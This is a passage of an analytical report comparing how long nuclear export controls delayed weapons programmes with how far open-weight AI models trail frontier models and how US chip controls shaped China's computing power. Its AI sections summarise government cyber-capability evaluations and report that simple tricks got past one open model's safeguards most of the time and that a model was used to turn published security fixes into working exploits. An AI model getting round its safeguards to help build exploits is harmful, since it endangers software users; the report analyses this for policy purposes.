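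Foreign help can even slow a project down. Hymans thinks that well-run projects gain much more from it than badly run ones. In Yugoslavia, he argues, scientific exchanges let the best physicists emigrate, so few remained when Tito ordered a bomb in 1974. Alexander Montgomery's statistical tests support Hymans's view over Fuhrmann's. Fuhrmann replies that Yugoslavia is nearly the only clear example and that India obviously benefited.

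Koch's thesis lists dates on which governments decided to speed up or slow down, which allows a rough comparison between periods. Her later book, *Nuclear Decisions*, divides the nuclear age into three eras of increasing restriction, the first ending in 1964 and the second in 1974. Among states that did not yet have a bomb, seven of the ten decisions up to 1964 were to speed up, as were 18 of the 25 from 1975 on, almost the same share. Tighter rules do not seem to have made governments that were already trying more willing to slow down.

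However, states gave up more often after 1975. Seven of the programmes on her list ended without a bomb after that year, including those of Argentina, Brazil and Taiwan. Only two or three had done so before, apart from those of Germany and Japan, which ended with defeat in 1945. The difference is large, but it can't be clearly attributed to supplier controls, because American sanctions became more predictable in the same years and both Argentina and Brazil replaced military governments with civilian ones.

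### Stopping exporters from undercutting each other

Eliza Gheorghe's 2019 article on the nuclear market makes the most ambitious case for controls. She argues that exporters compete for customers, who can use that competition to get lower prices, better equipment and looser rules. Only great powers can stop this, by forcing the exporters to act together. She expects them to do this easily when one power dominates, less easily when there are two, and hardly at all when several are competing fiercely.

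India took advantage of competition between nuclear suppliers in the 1950s. Homi Bhabha, who ran its nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow in 1955 just as the Americans were arranging to build a research reactor near Bombay, then left them unsure what he had agreed to. Britain supplied a reactor design the same year, partly because it feared losing the market to France and the United States. India later used a Canadian reactor and American reprocessing technology to produce the plutonium for its 1974 test.

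After that test the United States and the Soviet Union pressed France and West Germany to join their new Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries that lacked them. South Korea was an early target. Washington warned Seoul and persuaded France to withdraw from its reprocessing deal with South Korea in return for compensation, and Canada threatened to withhold reactors. Before the deal collapsed, American analysts thought South Korea could have a bomb within ten years. Its scientists tried enriching uranium on a small scale instead but found that they could not make enough, and by 1981 the government had ended the effort.

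Gheorghe also quotes Romania's prime minister, who told Soviet leaders in 1967 that Romania did not intend to build a bomb because it could not, and added, "If it could, it probably would."

Her main evidence is a count of new nuclear states, with seven from 1945 to 1974, two from 1975 to 1990, and one from 1991 to 2014. The early count overstates the support for the theory because it includes the United States and Britain, which are not on her own list of countries that the nuclear market helped. Without them, the rate is one new nuclear state every six years before the Suppliers Group formed and one every eight years from then until 1990. The rate fell sharply after 1990, when far fewer governments were trying to build a bomb and the United States was powerful enough to press exporters outside the group as well.

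The count also measures prevention better than delay. South Africa and Pakistan, the two states that got the bomb between 1975 and 1990, had begun before the exporters organised, so the controls covered only part of their projects. Gheorghe's strongest point is that no state that began seeking a bomb in the later Cold War got one. Hymans's start date for North Korea would make it an exception. She replies, in effect, that North Korea supports her argument, because it had to get enrichment technology from Pakistan, a supplier outside the group.

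Her theory also depends on the leading powers sharing an interest in restriction, which is hard to achieve for AI. The Suppliers Group worked because two rival superpowers both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else, and they never used the group against each other. American chip controls target the other leading power, which has a strong reason to undercut them.

### When the technology gets easier

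In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, R. Scott Kemp (2014) argues that supplier controls have been growing less effective for decades. He studied the centrifuge programs of twenty countries, along with declassified American and British government assessments. Most countries that enrich uranium now use gas centrifuges. He concluded that nearly any state could develop a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that exporters can control. Plants that use these centrifuges are also hard to detect. If he is right, a ban on sales does little more than make building centrifuges less convenient.

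Kemp told MIT News' *3 Questions* that technology was once a real barrier, but that the barrier slowly disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s as ordinary manufacturing improved. More than a dozen countries in his study developed centrifuges independently, and existing policies would not have stopped them. Most never built a weapon. He thinks governments can no longer control the means of building a bomb and should now work on the reasons that states want one, such as insecurity and prestige.

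Kemp makes one exception, which brings him close to Hymans. A state still has to know how to run a research programme, and Libya and possibly Iraq did not. Kemp says technology barriers can make the internal weaknesses of such countries worse.

The main problem for Kemp's account is that several states behaved as though centrifuges were hard to make. Libya ordered its equipment from abroad. Iran decided in 1985 to develop its own enrichment, found that its scientists lacked the experience, and turned to the black market. Both states may have bought the technology only to save effort. But Iran still spent decades working on the technology it bought from Pakistan, which suggests that in some countries the basic centrifuge was harder to build than Kemp's history implies.

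Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, took a more moderate view. He wrote that the usual controls hardly affect exporters of weapons technology such as North Korea, though in some cases the controls may slow a buyer's programme or raise its cost. Gheorghe and Kemp could both accept this, but they disagree about how long the delay lasts, and Kemp's account implies that it gets shorter as ordinary industry improves.

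Iran still had no bomb in late 2026, 41 years after the start date that Hymans uses, but those years cannot be read as a delay caused by export controls. They reflect hesitation, sabotage, bombing and diplomacy as well as supply. Iran's government has not spent all that time trying to build a bomb. According to Koch's chronology, it suspended weapons-related work in 2003 and restarted enrichment in 2006. Gheorghe classes Iran as a hedger, a state that builds the means to make a bomb and stops short of making one. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June 2025.

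### When a refusal makes a state build its own

Controls can also speed up a project by convincing a government that it cannot rely on others. Britain is the usual example. It had worked with the United States on the wartime bomb, but in 1946 Congress passed a law that ended this cooperation. In January 1947 the British government formally decided to build its own bomb, which it tested in 1952.

Koch's chronology shows that a British cabinet committee considered building a bomb in December 1945, before Congress passed the law, but failed to agree. The American refusal to share probably helped to settle an argument that was already under way. Britain's decision in 1958 is better evidence that the refusal mattered. When the United States was again willing to share, Britain chose to rely on American weapons and keep only a small arsenal of its own making.

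China reacted more strongly when the Soviet Union stopped helping it in 1960. It began a crash programme and tested a bomb four years later. Nobody can know whether Soviet help would have produced one sooner. But China tested its bomb three years ahead of a target that dated from when it still expected that help, so any delay was probably small.

Pakistan decided to seek a bomb in 1972, after losing a war with India and two years before the Indian test that led exporters to organise, so a refusal was not what started its programme. But the prospect of controls did affect its timing. In June 1974, a month after the Indian test, Pakistan's prime minister ordered the work to speed up to get as far as possible before the new restrictions took effect. Announcing controls before they are in place therefore gives a determined buyer a reason to hurry. France later backed out of selling Pakistan a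 reprocessing plant, and Pakistan put more effort into enrichment, using designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had brought from the Netherlands.

India, by contrast, slowed its programme after other countries stopped their nuclear assistance following its 1974 test. The government had decided on the slowdown by 1976, and the programme did not accelerate again until 1981. Domestic politics contributed, since the prime minister who took office in 1977 disliked the bomb, but the loss of assistance seems to have delayed the programme by several years, even though it came after the test.

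These cases suggest that refusal pushes a state to become self-sufficient when its leaders already want the bomb and have the engineers to build it. Britain and China met both conditions. Libya had money and ambition but few engineers, and it did not become self-sufficient when suppliers refused it.

### How much time the controls added

The best estimate comes from comparing similar countries rather than the two averages. Like most of the later states, China and India were large and poor when they began. China took nine years and India took ten. Their average of nine and a half years is a reasonable guess at how long a poor but determined state would have needed without the later controls. The table compares the three later successes with that figure.

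| Project | Years taken | Difference from 9.5 years | Other influences on the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1974 to 1979 | 5 | 4.5 shorter | Was already building its own enrichment plant |
| Pakistan, 1972 to its 1983 test without a nuclear explosion | 11 | 1.5 longer | Stolen designs; a start before the controls |
| Pakistan, 1972 to a bomb that aircraft could deliver, 1986 | 14 | 4.5 longer | American tolerance in the 1980s |
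| North Korea, 1980 to its first test, 2006 | 26 | 16.5 longer | An eight-year freeze; economic collapse; weak management |

Pakistan is the most useful of these cases because it kept trying and because suppliers refused it the plant it wanted. Its 1983 date is more comparable to India's first test, since neither country had a weapon ready to use at that point. The later date allows for the possibility that the controls also delayed turning a design into a usable weapon. The two dates give an added delay of between one and a half and four and a half years.

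This comparison could understate the effect of controls on a project that faced them from the start, because China had lost its Soviet help and Pakistan began before the controls came into force. But Pakistan was smaller and had less industry than China or India, so it might have been slower even without controls.

South Africa and North Korea help set limits on the estimated delay. South Africa finished faster than either China or India, so controls may add almost no time for a state that can already make its own bomb material. North Korea took 16.5 extra years, or 8.5 after subtracting the freeze it negotiated with the United States. Supply controls can explain only part of those 8.5 years, because economic collapse and poor management also slowed the work. If supply controls account for half, they added about four years, close to the upper figure for Pakistan.

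Supplier controls alone probably added between one and five years to a determined state's project, most likely two or three. Without them, the project would have taken nine or ten years, so the increase was roughly 10 to 50 per cent. The range already allows for leaks, since Pakistan and North Korea both used smuggled technology. It rests mainly on Pakistan's case, and other historians could defend a figure of zero or of seven years. A figure of ten would be right only if the controls explained the whole gap between Hymans's averages, including the part he attributes to bad management and the part that depends on when North Korea's project began.

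## How far followers are behind the leading AI models

Historians can count how many years a nuclear weapons programme took because it has a clear milestone, the first successful test. AI development has no equivalent, so researchers give many models the same benchmarks and work out how long ago the best model had the score that a follower has now.

The best models are closed, meaning customers can use them only through computers the owner controls. Most measurements of the gap compare them with open-weight models. That gap is also a fair measure of how far China trails the United States, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and China's closed models seem no better. In data that Epoch AI, a research group, published in May 2026, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150, while Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6, released the same day, scored 152.

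### Turning scores into months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between each major open-weight release since May 2024 and the day a public closed model first reached the same score. The scores come from an index by the company Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. It scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, came out on 1 December with a score of 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier.

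By 3 December the two lags had grown to 93 and 177 days. A published model's score doesn't change, so the lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Followers therefore look closest just after a release. The lag also depends on which release date is used. According to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot's customers could use the model from 23 October, 12 days before anyone could download it, so the company itself was only 52 days behind.

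Amazon faces no export controls, yet its model Ergo trails by almost twice as long as Moonshot's, which is a reason not to read too much into any of these figures.

A month of lag also does not always represent the same difference in ability. Raschka's scores imply that the best closed model improved by less than 14 points between early June and the end of August, and by more than 31 points between then and 3 December. A follower three months behind in December therefore had a larger gap in ability to close than one three months behind in August. Zvi Mowshowitz made the same point in July, writing in *On Kimi K3* that "the months are denser now".

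### What distorts the figure

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, was between two and almost seven months behind the leading models, depending on the comparison. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) did so in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The blogger yaroslavvb compared it with closed models on the main Artificial Analysis index in *How far behind is open-source AI?*.

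| Test | Source of the result | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard coding benchmarks | Z.ai | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index | yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short hacking tasks | AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Several hacking benchmarks combined | CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All subjects combined | CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
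| Simulated attack on a company network | AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Estimates of the lag vary even more for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. It was 2.2 months behind on yaroslavvb's chart, but Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a much longer lag.

Z.ai's own figure is the most favourable, and CAISI found a reason to distrust it. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Developers can train a model on problems that resemble a public test, but they cannot easily do this for a private one. *How far behind are open models?* reports the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models four to six months behind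 on the public ones and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

Tuning to the tests may not explain the whole difference, since private tests are often newer and harder, and a lag is difficult to see on easy tests. On a set of competition mathematics problems, for example, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and Anthropic's much stronger Mythos Preview scored 99.5. People who use the models also notice a gap that doesn't show up in the public tests. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) gave Kimi K3 a higher combined score than Fable 5 but still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work.

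The true lag is longer than the public one because laboratories have stronger models that they have not released. Raschka counts only models that the public could use, so he leaves out Mythos Preview. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They estimate that about 114 days passed between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5, its public counterpart. Adding this to Ergo's lag of 175 days gives about 289 days, or nine and a half months, minus the time Amazon took to release Ergo after finishing it. The public lag is still the right measure for criminals, who cannot use an unreleased model unless they steal it.

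Finally, the scores are imprecise. Epoch AI's confidence interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148 to 159. The lower end is below the score of GPT-5, released in August 2025, and the upper end is above that of GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. Some of that error probably affects all models alike, which would make comparisons between them more reliable than the interval implies, but a difference of a month or two between estimates of the lag is too small to be meaningful.

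### Whether the gap has narrowed since 2023

Cloutier and colleagues, who provide the longest comparison, divide the years since 2022 into three periods, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open models took to overtake the first leading closed model of each period. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in March 2023, kept its lead for about 17 months, until Meta's Llama 3.1 405B passed it in July 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview, the first of the reasoning models, kept its lead for eight and a half months, and Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the period in which models work as agents, kept its lead for 4.8 months.

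They conclude that the catch-up time halves in each period, but three cases are weak evidence for that trend. They also report that GPT-5.2, a rival released within weeks of Opus 4.5, led for six months. By that measure, the catch-up time would have fallen by less than a third in the latest period, rather than by half.

Raschka's figures show no such halving. He puts Llama 3.1 405B only 71 days behind at its release, because it had caught up with a much newer closed model than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Cloutier and colleagues' method does not account for how far a follower overshoots its target. On Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind that November. These last three figures suggest some narrowing, but Llama's earlier 71 days is almost as low as the latest figure.

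Other series disagree about the trend partly because they start at different points. On yaroslavvb's chart, the gap was widest in December 2024, at 9.8 months, and had fallen to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. According to *How far behind are open models?*, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. A series that starts in December 2024 therefore shows followers catching up much faster than one that starts a month later. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025 and at four months for the first five months of 2026, a difference within the margin of error.

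The lag in hacking shrank for a time. AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, and four to seven months in July 2026. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) suggests that the lag has broadly held since then.

Followers have almost certainly come closer since 2023, when they needed more than a year to match a leading model. The evidence for further narrowing since early 2025 is mixed, and forecasts that extend the trend to a lag of zero are likely to be wrong. Dborin's *Prediction* used the trend to forecast that a frontier open model would arrive on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date.

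### Kimi K3 and the lag in hacking

In *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), the news site Axios said that China had caught up when Moonshot presented Kimi K3 in July 2026. It cited the testing company Arena, which found that Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites.

A week later, on 23 July, the two government institutes published a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability, based on two tests (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, and scores how far it gets towards a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Attacking it requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The comparison score for American models on ExploitBench comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind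 US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws used to run any code the attacker chose, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, and the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone first gave it access. The test network had no defenders, and the models were not penalised for setting off alarms, so a real attack would be harder. The institutes had also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary customers would have got less help from those models than the table suggests.

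The assessment gives no lag in months, but other results allow a rough lower limit. Raschka's 95-day lag runs from 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, so Kimi K3 was about as good as GPT-5.5 in general. But in CAISI's earlier tests GPT-5.5 scored 41 per cent on ExploitBench, well above Kimi K3's 32. Although the two sets of tests differed slightly, Kimi K3's lag in writing exploits was probably longer than its 95-day lag in general ability.

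Epoch AI's figures support this. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, with closed models and found a lag of six to seven months, longer than Epoch's general average of four. But open-weight models do not always lag further in dangerous skills, since CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than overall.

The two lags can differ because developers choose what to train for. A company that sells coding tools focuses on coding, which also improves hacking to some extent, while skills such as laboratory biology may get little attention. Long attacks also require a model to keep to a plan over many steps, which short tests do not measure. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as another possible reason. Developers can also hold a skill back. Constantin (2026),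 in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot had removed hacking data before publishing the weights. If so, the precaution achieved little, since AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5 some five months before the Kimi weights came out.

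### What changes when the weights are public

Until a follower publishes its model, other actors lag the leaders by different amounts. Moonshot may be three months behind, a small country several years, and a criminal gang might never be able to train anything comparable. If Moonshot publishes its model, anyone who can run it reaches Moonshot's level at once. They will still be behind the newest closed systems, but not on tasks the published model can do.

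Running the largest models takes a lot of hardware. Even at half a byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters fill 1.4 terabytes, more than the combined memory of nine Nvidia H200 chips. Renting is much cheaper than buying. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. People who want to run a model at home have to wait longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

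Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete exploits on its own, an ability Anthropic had first announced four months earlier in Mythos Preview. Simple tricks got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time. Fasano and colleagues published this for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and sells only closed models, but Epoch AI reached a similar view of the model's ability. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, describe using GLM-5.3 to attack six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. The model worked from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Barry's lag of six to seven months is compatible with Anthropic's four, because a model can cross the threshold for a dangerous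 task while still scoring below the first model that crossed it.

Everyone who relies on downloaded models therefore depends on what a few companies decide to publish. If the Chinese companies had kept their weights private, the best downloadable model on 3 December would have been at least as good as Ergo, which was about six months behind. Their releases shortened the lag for everyone else by up to three months.

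## What chip export controls have done to China's AI

The Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models built them while the United States was trying to limit their supply of chips. The limits have changed almost every year since 2022, and Chinese companies have found ways around each version. The effect of the controls is the difference between the computing power China has and what it would have if Nvidia had been free to sell it any chip.

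### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred sales to China of any AI chip as capable as Nvidia's A100, a model from 2020, and tightened its limits on chipmaking machines. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which the newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes as roughly equal to the A100 and H100 in arithmetic but slower at exchanging data with other chips. The department banned these too in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15 per cent of the arithmetic power of its contemporary, the H200, and Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of them. In December 2024 the department added high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor, to the restrictions.

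The Biden administration's last rule, the "diffusion rule" of January 2025, covered model weights as well as chips and applied well beyond China. It offered the best chips to countries and companies that accepted security conditions, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025.

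The Trump administration had already required a licence for exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that it reversed this decision three months later, but China then restricted H20 imports itself. In September the Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to subsidiaries of the listed companies. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* says Washington backed down after Beijing escalated a dispute over rare earths, and a notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended the extension until 9 November 2026.

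In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if it paid the government 25 per cent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 has about nine times the processing power that the ordinary rules allow. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set out the detailed terms. For each type of chip, an exporter may ship China at most half as many as it ships to American customers, and the buyer must stop banned parties from using the chips remotely.

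Renting chips remained legal, but on 16 November 2026 the department also issued a rule that, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), covers foreign data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists Malaysia and four other countries among its targets. The rule formally appeared on 19 November, and operators have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers.

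Nvidia has stopped shipping H200-class chips to China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth in the third quarter and left them out of its forecast for the fourth. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) reports that the company said on 30 November it would make smaller cloud firms verify who uses its chips and where.

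### Why chips are hard to replace

Before the controls, Nvidia supplied about 90 per cent of China's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Chinese companies face two obstacles to making equivalent chips domestically.

Without ASML's most advanced lithography machines, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to print each fine layer of circuits in several passes on older machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips. SMIC does not publish the share of its chips that work. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, thinks SMIC cannot get beyond the 7-nanometre generation of manufacturing, which Nvidia last used for the A100 in 2020.

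The other obstacle is memory. Three companies, two in South Korea and one in the United States, make nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory. McGuire cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that Huawei could have obtained processors for up to 1.5 million AI chips in 2025 but would finish only 200,000 to 300,000, because it lacked the memory for the rest. On those figures, memory limited Huawei's output more than lithography did.

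Neither limit is complete. ChinaTalk argues that Chinese chip and memory makers could not sustain even their current small output without foreign tools, and criticizes the Trump administration for doing almost nothing to restrict those tools further. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of tools, partly to copy them, and has set up its own toolmaker, SiCarrier.

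### Where China's computing power comes from

Researchers usually measure AI computing power in H100-equivalents, a chip's peak rate of 8-bit calculations divided by that of Nvidia's H100. An H800 counts as one and an H20 as about 0.15. The unit suits training better than running a finished model, which depends more on memory. According to ChinaTalk, the H20 may beat the H100 at running models.

The table shows estimates of China's total at the end of 2025, with 90 per cent ranges where the researchers gave them. The figures in the last column come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) and King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026).

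| Source of computing power | ChinaTalk | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 (395,000 to 570,000) | About 1.2 million together with Chinese-made chips, implied by Epoch AI |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 (560,000 to 1.1 million) | Included above |
| Smuggled | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million), Epoch AI |
| Rented abroad | 1.0 million (600,000 to 1.8 million) | 670,000 to 9 million, probably near the low end, King |
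| Total | 2.8 million (1.8 to 4.8 million) | About 2.5 million |

The totals are close, but the two columns share some data, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. A better check is a second ChinaTalk study, by Nick Corvino, which worked backwards from the computing power it would take to train and run China's models. It also came to roughly 2.8 million. The two ChinaTalk analysts compared their work only after they had finished.

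Chinese companies stockpiled many of their foreign chips in the gaps between one rule and the next. They bought about 198,000 A100s before October 2022 and about 116,000 H800s in the following year. H20s make up almost half of the legal total, even though each chip is weak.

**Smuggling.** Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first started with the alleged cases in indictments and news reports, which total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch discounted chips that may never have reached China and assumed that the known cases were about a quarter of the total, which gave an estimate of about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of black-market dealers in China by their likely sales and gave about 700,000.

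Two cases make up nine-tenths of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 and could not find 50,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had bought, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026). Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, the alleged total falls by about two-fifths.

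SemiAnalysis's *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a much higher estimate, putting the power use of the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. The number of H100-equivalents depends on the mix of chips. Grunewald reckons that the $2.5 billion of servers in the Supermicro case would need over 100 megawatts, and Epoch AI counts them as 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts is at most about 2.1 million H100-equivalents. If the chips were all of the older H100 generation, the total would be 1.5 million or fewer, in line with the upper figure in Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs*.

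The SemiAnalysis figure runs into 2026 and comes from a private model, so outsiders cannot check it fully. The public evidence comes from trade records. China reports receiving 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Part of that gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made, Taiwan records where it shipped them, and many of the servers are ordinary. But servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they are AI machines. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* makes a narrower comparison and finds that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending $0.6 billion.

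There is far less direct proof. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in the records it examined. It warns that this almost certainly understates the total.

Chinese companies could legally rent even Nvidia's newest chips if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company had its headquarters in China. King reached her lower figure by adding up reported deals. Her upper figure is everything on the rental market that American AI laboratories had not taken, so it is a ceiling rather than an estimate of actual use. ChinaTalk doubts that China can use rented chips for large-scale training, because sending data over long distances causes delays. That objection seems weak, since a company can run all its training inside one foreign data centre.

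The November rule targets this source, which makes up about a third of ChinaTalk's total. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that, by SemiAnalysis's count, customers had since delayed or cancelled $12.6 billion of cloud business. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad.

Grunewald estimated on 11 November that only about 40,000 H200s, or about 40,000 H100-equivalents, had entered mainland China under the new licences. Nvidia's sales figure of $2.4 billion implies almost 100,000 chips at $25,000 each, the price Epoch AI uses for some of the smuggled H100s. On either figure, the licences have added far less than smuggling or renting. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* attributes the slow start to regulatory delays, while Beijing was pressing companies to buy Chinese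 chips.

Grunewald concludes that smuggled and rented chips make up almost half of China's AI computing power, and ChinaTalk's figures imply slightly more than half. China therefore has roughly twice the AI computing power it would have if the controls had blocked both smuggling and renting.

### The ratio with and without the controls

Epoch AI analysed customs records and found that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes, a ratio of about seven to one. ChinaTalk's figures put China's share at 9 per cent of a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents, excluding rented chips. Including rented chips raises China's total to 2.8 million and lowers the ratio to about five to one.

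Some published ratios are much higher. King projects that in 2026 China will own less than 5 per cent as much computing power as America, a ratio of over 20 to one, but she excludes what Chinese companies rent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent of the world total, excluding smuggled chips. These figures show what the controls would achieve if Chinese companies could not get around them by renting or smuggling.

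Without controls, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power would have depended on China's share of the world's chips. Chip factories and memory makers have been selling all they can produce, so extra Chinese purchases would mostly have left fewer chips for other buyers. If China's share were c and the United States got four-fifths of the rest, as it does now, the ratio would be 0.8 × (1 − c) / c.

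| China's share of world AI computing power | American to Chinese ratio |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent (now, excluding rented chips) | 7.2 |
| 15 per cent | 4.5 |
| 20 per cent | 3.2 |
| 25 per cent | 2.4 |

McGuire notes that Nvidia earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China before the controls. If Chinese companies had kept buying that share, the United States would have had about three times as much computing power as China. But the share would probably have fallen even without the controls, because American spending on AI rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, which leaves them less to spend on chips. Beijing's own limits on imports would have reduced the share further from 2025. Without the controls, China's share would therefore plausibly have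 been 15 to 25 per cent, giving the United States 2.4 to 4.5 times as much computing power.

Given a present ratio of between five and seven, the controls have multiplied the American advantage by between 1.1 and 3, most likely by about two. The United States would have been well ahead without them. If SemiAnalysis is right about smuggling, the effect is smaller. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with SemiAnalysis's 1.5 million would raise China's total to about 3.9 million and cut the present ratio to 3.7, close to what it might have been with no controls. This calculation understates the ratio somewhat, because the SemiAnalysis figure includes chips from 2026 and the world total of 20 million does not.

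The US advantage over China in computing power is larger in new chips than in the existing stock. The Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think-tank paper published while the H200 decision was pending, estimated that without exports or smuggling the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power made in 2026 as China. The range depends on whether developers can use 4-bit arithmetic, a fast but less precise method that Nvidia's newer chips support and the H200 does not. Unlimited H200 sales would have cut the advantage to between about 1.3 and 6.7 times.

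Neither case happened. Some chips leaked, so the real ratio is below 21, but licensed sales were tiny. McGuire had warned that China could get three million H200s in 2026, more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The actual number is perhaps 100,000 or fewer.

### What Chinese developers say they lack

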